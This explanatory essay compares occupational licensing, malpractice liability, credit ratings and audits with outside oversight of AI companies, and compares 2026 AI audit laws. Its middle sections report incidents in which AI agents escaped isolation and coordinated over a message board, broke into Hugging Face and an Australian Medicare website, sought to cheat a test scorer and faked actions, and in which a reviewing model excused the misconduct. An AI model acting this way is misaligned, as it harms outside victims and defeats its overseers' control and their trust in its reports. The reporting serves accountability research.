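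A White House review, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), found that stricter licensing improved quality in only 2 of 12 studies and raised prices in 9 of 11. Most such studies compare strict rules with looser ones, so they don't show what would happen without licensing. A basic standard probably protects patients when the worst practitioners are dangerous, but each further requirement adds less protection and raises prices further.

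Patients still have to trust the board, and its members usually belong to the profession. In North Carolina, practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the dental board. The board sent dozens of letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, mostly after dentists complained about these competitors' low prices. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that such a board is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it.

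Licensing an AI system would be harder than licensing a doctor. An examination tests only a sample of what a doctor needs to know, but a person who answers the questions well has usually picked up other skills during training. An AI that answers them equally well may lack those skills. The models in Bean and colleagues' study did well on written cases but were little help to the people who consulted them. A developer may also replace a model within months and would need a new licence each time.

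### What can a patient recover afterwards?

If the surgeon carelessly injures the patient, she can sue, but she has to show that he fell below the proper standard. English courts have taken that standard largely from doctors. In *Bolam* (1957) the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. The House of Lords added in 1997 that the practice must withstand logical analysis. The patient needs an expert witness to say what the practice is, so the court faces Learned Hand's problem again if the surgeon's expert disagrees.

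Few patients injured by negligence sue. In a review of about 30,000 hospital records from New York, doctors thought that negligence had injured 280 patients, eight of whom had sued (Localio et al., 1991). The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as negligence, so 280 is uncertain, but no plausible correction would bring it close to eight.

Courts and insurers do better with the cases that reach them. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert and colleagues, 2006), doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims. Patients received money in 73 per cent of the cases where an error had caused the injury and in 28 per cent of those without an error. The average claim took five years, and for every dollar of compensation, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and other expenses.

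Liability also changes how doctors treat everybody else. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared American service members, who could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, with their families, who could. Patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less hospital care, measured by cost, and the researchers found no sign that their health was worse. The threat of a lawsuit therefore seems to have led to some overtreatment. Liability worked much better in the credence-goods experiments, but there a computer had a record of which treatment every buyer needed.

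### Ratings that investors had to use

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale with triple-A at the top. John Moody began rating American railway bonds in 1909 and sold the ratings to investors in printed manuals. Around 1970, when photocopiers had made the manuals easy to share, rating agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared two agencies that made this change at different times. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Between those years, Moody's gave higher ratings on average than Standard & Poor's. Once Standard & Poor's began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

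A higher rating can still be accurate, and the agencies kept a good reputation for rating corporate bonds. Thousands of companies issued these bonds, so no single customer mattered much, and the agencies had decades of data on which companies had failed to pay. Neither was true of the mortgage securities they rated in growing numbers from the 1980s.

To make such a security, a bank collects thousands of home loans and sells senior and junior claims on the repayments. The senior claims lose nothing until the junior ones are worthless, so they can be very safe even when the loans are risky, as long as the loans don't all default together.

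Suppose that each of 100 loans has a 10 per cent chance of default and that the senior investors lose money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the senior investors have a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of losing money. Now suppose that house prices collapse in one period out of ten, and that 40 per cent of borrowers default in those periods, compared with about 7 per cent otherwise. The average default rate is still 10 per cent, but the senior investors now lose money about one time in ten. Somebody who looked only at the average default rate would miss this hundredfold increase in risk.

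The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash of 2008, found in its 2011 report that Moody's had no model designed for subprime mortgage securities until late 2006. By then it had rated nearly 19,000 of them. A few large banks brought most of the business. Unlike a railway, which could not easily change its tracks to get a better rating, these banks could adjust a security until it just earned the rating they wanted. They could also take their business to a rival agency.

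Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its triple-A rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. In 2006 it gave 30 of these ratings every working day, and it later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year. Downgraded securities did not necessarily lose money, and Ospina and Uhlig (2018) calculated that triple-A securities backed directly by home loans had lost only 2.3 per cent on average by the end of 2013. Many securities built from pieces of other mortgage securities did far worse, but that figure excludes them. Low average losses by 2013 were also little help to an investor who had to sell in 2008, when nobody knew which triple-A ratings to believe.

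Investors who doubted the ratings often could not legally ignore them. In 1936 the federal banking regulator barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using the ratings of agencies it recognised to set brokers' capital requirements, and rules for other investors followed. From 2002 an American bank typically needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of triple-A securities backed by the same mortgages. A bank that thought the ratings too generous and acted on that view would have tied up more money than its rivals.

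The law professor Frank Partnoy calls what the agencies sold "regulatory licences". An issuer would pay even for a rating that gave investors no information, because without one many investors could not legally buy its debt, or would need extra capital if they did. When a rule makes people rely on a source, the source has much less reason to be accurate, because it no longer loses customers when it is wrong.

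Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) required federal agencies to find the rules that relied on credit ratings, remove the references and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. A bank now has to judge for itself whether a borrower can meet its commitments, and it uses a formula instead of a rating to calculate the capital it needs for a mortgage security. Section 939A did not ban ratings or stop issuers from paying for them. Many private contracts and pension funds still require ratings, and the same three rating agencies still produce the great majority of them.

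Congress also tried liability. The Act exposed the agencies to lawsuits as experts if an issuer quoted their ratings in a prospectus, so they refused to let issuers quote them. SEC rules required prospectuses for many asset-backed securities to state the ratings, so issuers could not sell those securities to the public. Within days the SEC said it would not enforce that requirement. The agencies could avoid the new liability because the market could not function without them.

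### What does an auditor look at?

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that auditors usually examine an organisation's system for controlling its work, such as its written policies and record of complaints, rather than the work itself. Organisations then put effort into producing records that an auditor can inspect. A clean report reassures the public whether or not the work is good, and when something goes wrong, people demand more audits.

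For example, early trials suggested that surgical checklists greatly reduced deaths, and the Canadian province of Ontario told its hospitals to adopt them. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 of these hospitals, which reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. The death rate was 0.71 per cent before adoption and 0.65 per cent after, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor who counted completed checklists would have judged the policy a success, even though it had no clear effect on deaths.

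Power's critics can reply that results are sometimes unavailable. Meltdowns are too rare to show whether a nuclear plant is safe, so it is better to inspect its valves and training records. Auditors can also measure results when they are available. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a study conducted with regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, the auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit, while the true readings were often above it.

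For a random half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment combined these changes, it can't show which mattered most. A second person can also easily remeasure smoke from a chimney, but would find it hard to check a company's account of why its AI misbehaved.

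### Six days at OpenAI

AI companies' claims are hard for outsiders to check, especially claims about the dangers of their own systems. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws.

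OpenAI let in two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had set up a message board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

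The investigators could check some of what OpenAI gave them. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which could have left out agents that behaved differently. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler search, including some from the first set. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

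But they had to take a good deal from the company:

- They could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, which OpenAI said it had deactivated.
- They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, only ask for data from it.
- They had OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed no sign that it was untrue.
- OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general terms of the work.

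The investigators also depended on an AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material, because reading it all themselves would have taken too long. If a typical transcript ran to three million tokens, or a little over two million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours for each, and roughly a century of full-time work for all 1,300. But copies of the same model had made up about 5 per cent of the attackers, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and a reviewing copy suggested that this was less worrying because the other agents had approved it. Over 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained actions the agents had faked.

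METR reports all of this itself, which is a reason to trust its account. It also lists the questions it did not investigate, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's repairs would be enough. Some of the most damaging facts came out in OpenAI's report on the same day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its account, but OpenAI had engaged them.

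METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Being allowed to investigate again may matter more here than money. The investigators write that they knew their report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls during editing, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who displeases an AI company may lose access, much as a rating agency lost a fee when it displeased an issuer.

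A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that carries a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted AI companies to allow the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has. The board can compel companies to hand over evidence after a plane crash, and it controls its own report. METR has made a partly similar request. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR calls for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

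### An email to a public inbox

Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it, but the victim in the Medicare case had noticed nothing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government released in November 2026. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. A website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, denied the agent access to some information, so the agent broke in and took public and non-public data.

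OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later. It waited another 29 days before telling Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff opened the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability four days after that. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

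Once they knew where to look, the Australians could check part of OpenAI's account. Their testers confirmed the flaw, and their security team compared the server's logs with OpenAI's description. But they could not see what instructions the agent had received or how it had reasoned. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names but no patient records, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported.

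Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company promised to notify affected organisations immediately in future and to review tests going back to November 2025.

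The delay was too long, but late disclosure is not unique to AI companies. Services Australia had taken 50 days or more to report 71 per cent of its own data breaches to the privacy regulator, according to a government audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. After OpenAI's email, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask the company not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. So for two weeks the public depended on two organisations that both had reasons not to disclose the breach.

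Australia is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. If a company has only a 10 per cent chance of being caught concealing an incident, the penalty for concealment has to be more than ten times the harm the company would suffer from reporting, in fines and embarrassment. If the penalty is smaller, a heavy fine for late reporting could persuade a company that has missed the deadline not to report at all.

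### Who chooses the auditor?

Governments passed several laws in 2026 on outside examination of AI companies, and the companies made their own promises. The table compares these laws and promises, along with the European Union's earlier AI Act.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the examiner | Access | What it publishes | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, but the fee cannot depend on the result | All materials reasonably needed, possibly on site and without notes | A summary and a redacted report | The state can sue over violations, for up to $1 million at first and $3 million later |
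| California SB 813 | A developer that wants an audit can hire and pay a body the state has approved | Not fixed by the law | The approved body's methods, with no duty to publish results | A court may take the audit into account |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, which can appoint outside experts | Documents and the model itself, including source code | Limited by confidentiality rules | Orders to change or withdraw the model, and fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
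| White House accord and company pledges | The company | Whatever it agrees to | Whatever it agrees to | No legal penalty |

As of December 2026, neither American state's law obliges any company to undergo an audit, and neither state will have results soon. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 813, signed in September, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving auditors. The European Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although models already on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

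Illinois has the strongest audit requirement. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and have an independent auditor report each year on whether they have complied with the law. Because each company writes its own framework, a company could promise little, keep its promises and receive a clean report, much as Power would expect. However, the law sets the topics that a framework must cover and requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail.

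The penalties are small, since $3 million is only 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Illinois also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but its definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare breach.

California's SB 813 is a voluntary framework, so developers decide whether to take part, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The state checks the auditors and can suspend one that has a conflict of interest or misrepresents its findings. AB 1405, which the governor signed at the same time, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

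The final bill gives audits less weight in lawsuits than an early version did. Under the early version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Developers would then have been buying legal protection as well as an opinion, which would have given them a reason to look for a lenient examiner, as issuers of mortgage securities did. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

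Europe's arrangement is the closest to Gujarat's, because a public authority can choose the examiner and look at the model without the company's consent. The authority still has to find people who understand the model, and many of them work for AI companies or hope to. Illinois could adopt part of the same design with little new administration, because it already charges large developers for the cost of running the Act and could use that money to pay auditors it assigns itself.

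President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit his company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

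An embedded evaluator could learn much more than someone who visits for six days, and could notice a problem before it becomes an incident. But she would have more reason to avoid offending her hosts, because their invitation is voluntary and they can withdraw it. The mathematicians of AGMAI are under less of this pressure, though they also see far less.

### Why the AI cannot pay

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. In New York in 2023, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.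 The airline was held responsible for a chatbot it had chosen to offer its customers, and the lawyers for a brief they had signed.

An AI system owns nothing, so a court cannot take damages from it. It has no career that a licensing board could end, and its developer can replace a deleted copy. Koskinen's objection that nobody can take informed responsibility for an opaque system is about trust in science, and courts can decide who pays without settling it by asking who could have prevented the harm. A developer can change how a model behaves, while a hospital can decide which patients to use it for and whether a doctor reviews its answers.

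Criminal law is harder to apply, because the Australian offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said nobody had asked the agent to break in. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, a government task force is examining whether anyone broke the law and whether the law suits AI.

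Making the developer liable also has a limit, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets plans to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The average damage is $1 billion, but the company's average payment is only $100 million, since it would be bankrupt after the first $10 billion. A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth having, but the company would save money by leaving it out.

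The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power. Since 1957 it has required operators of large reactors to carry insurance, and it later made them contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. The law also caps total liability, so the public still bears the risk of the worst accidents. But insurers and other operators now stand to lose money if a plant is run badly, and they can afford engineers to inspect it.
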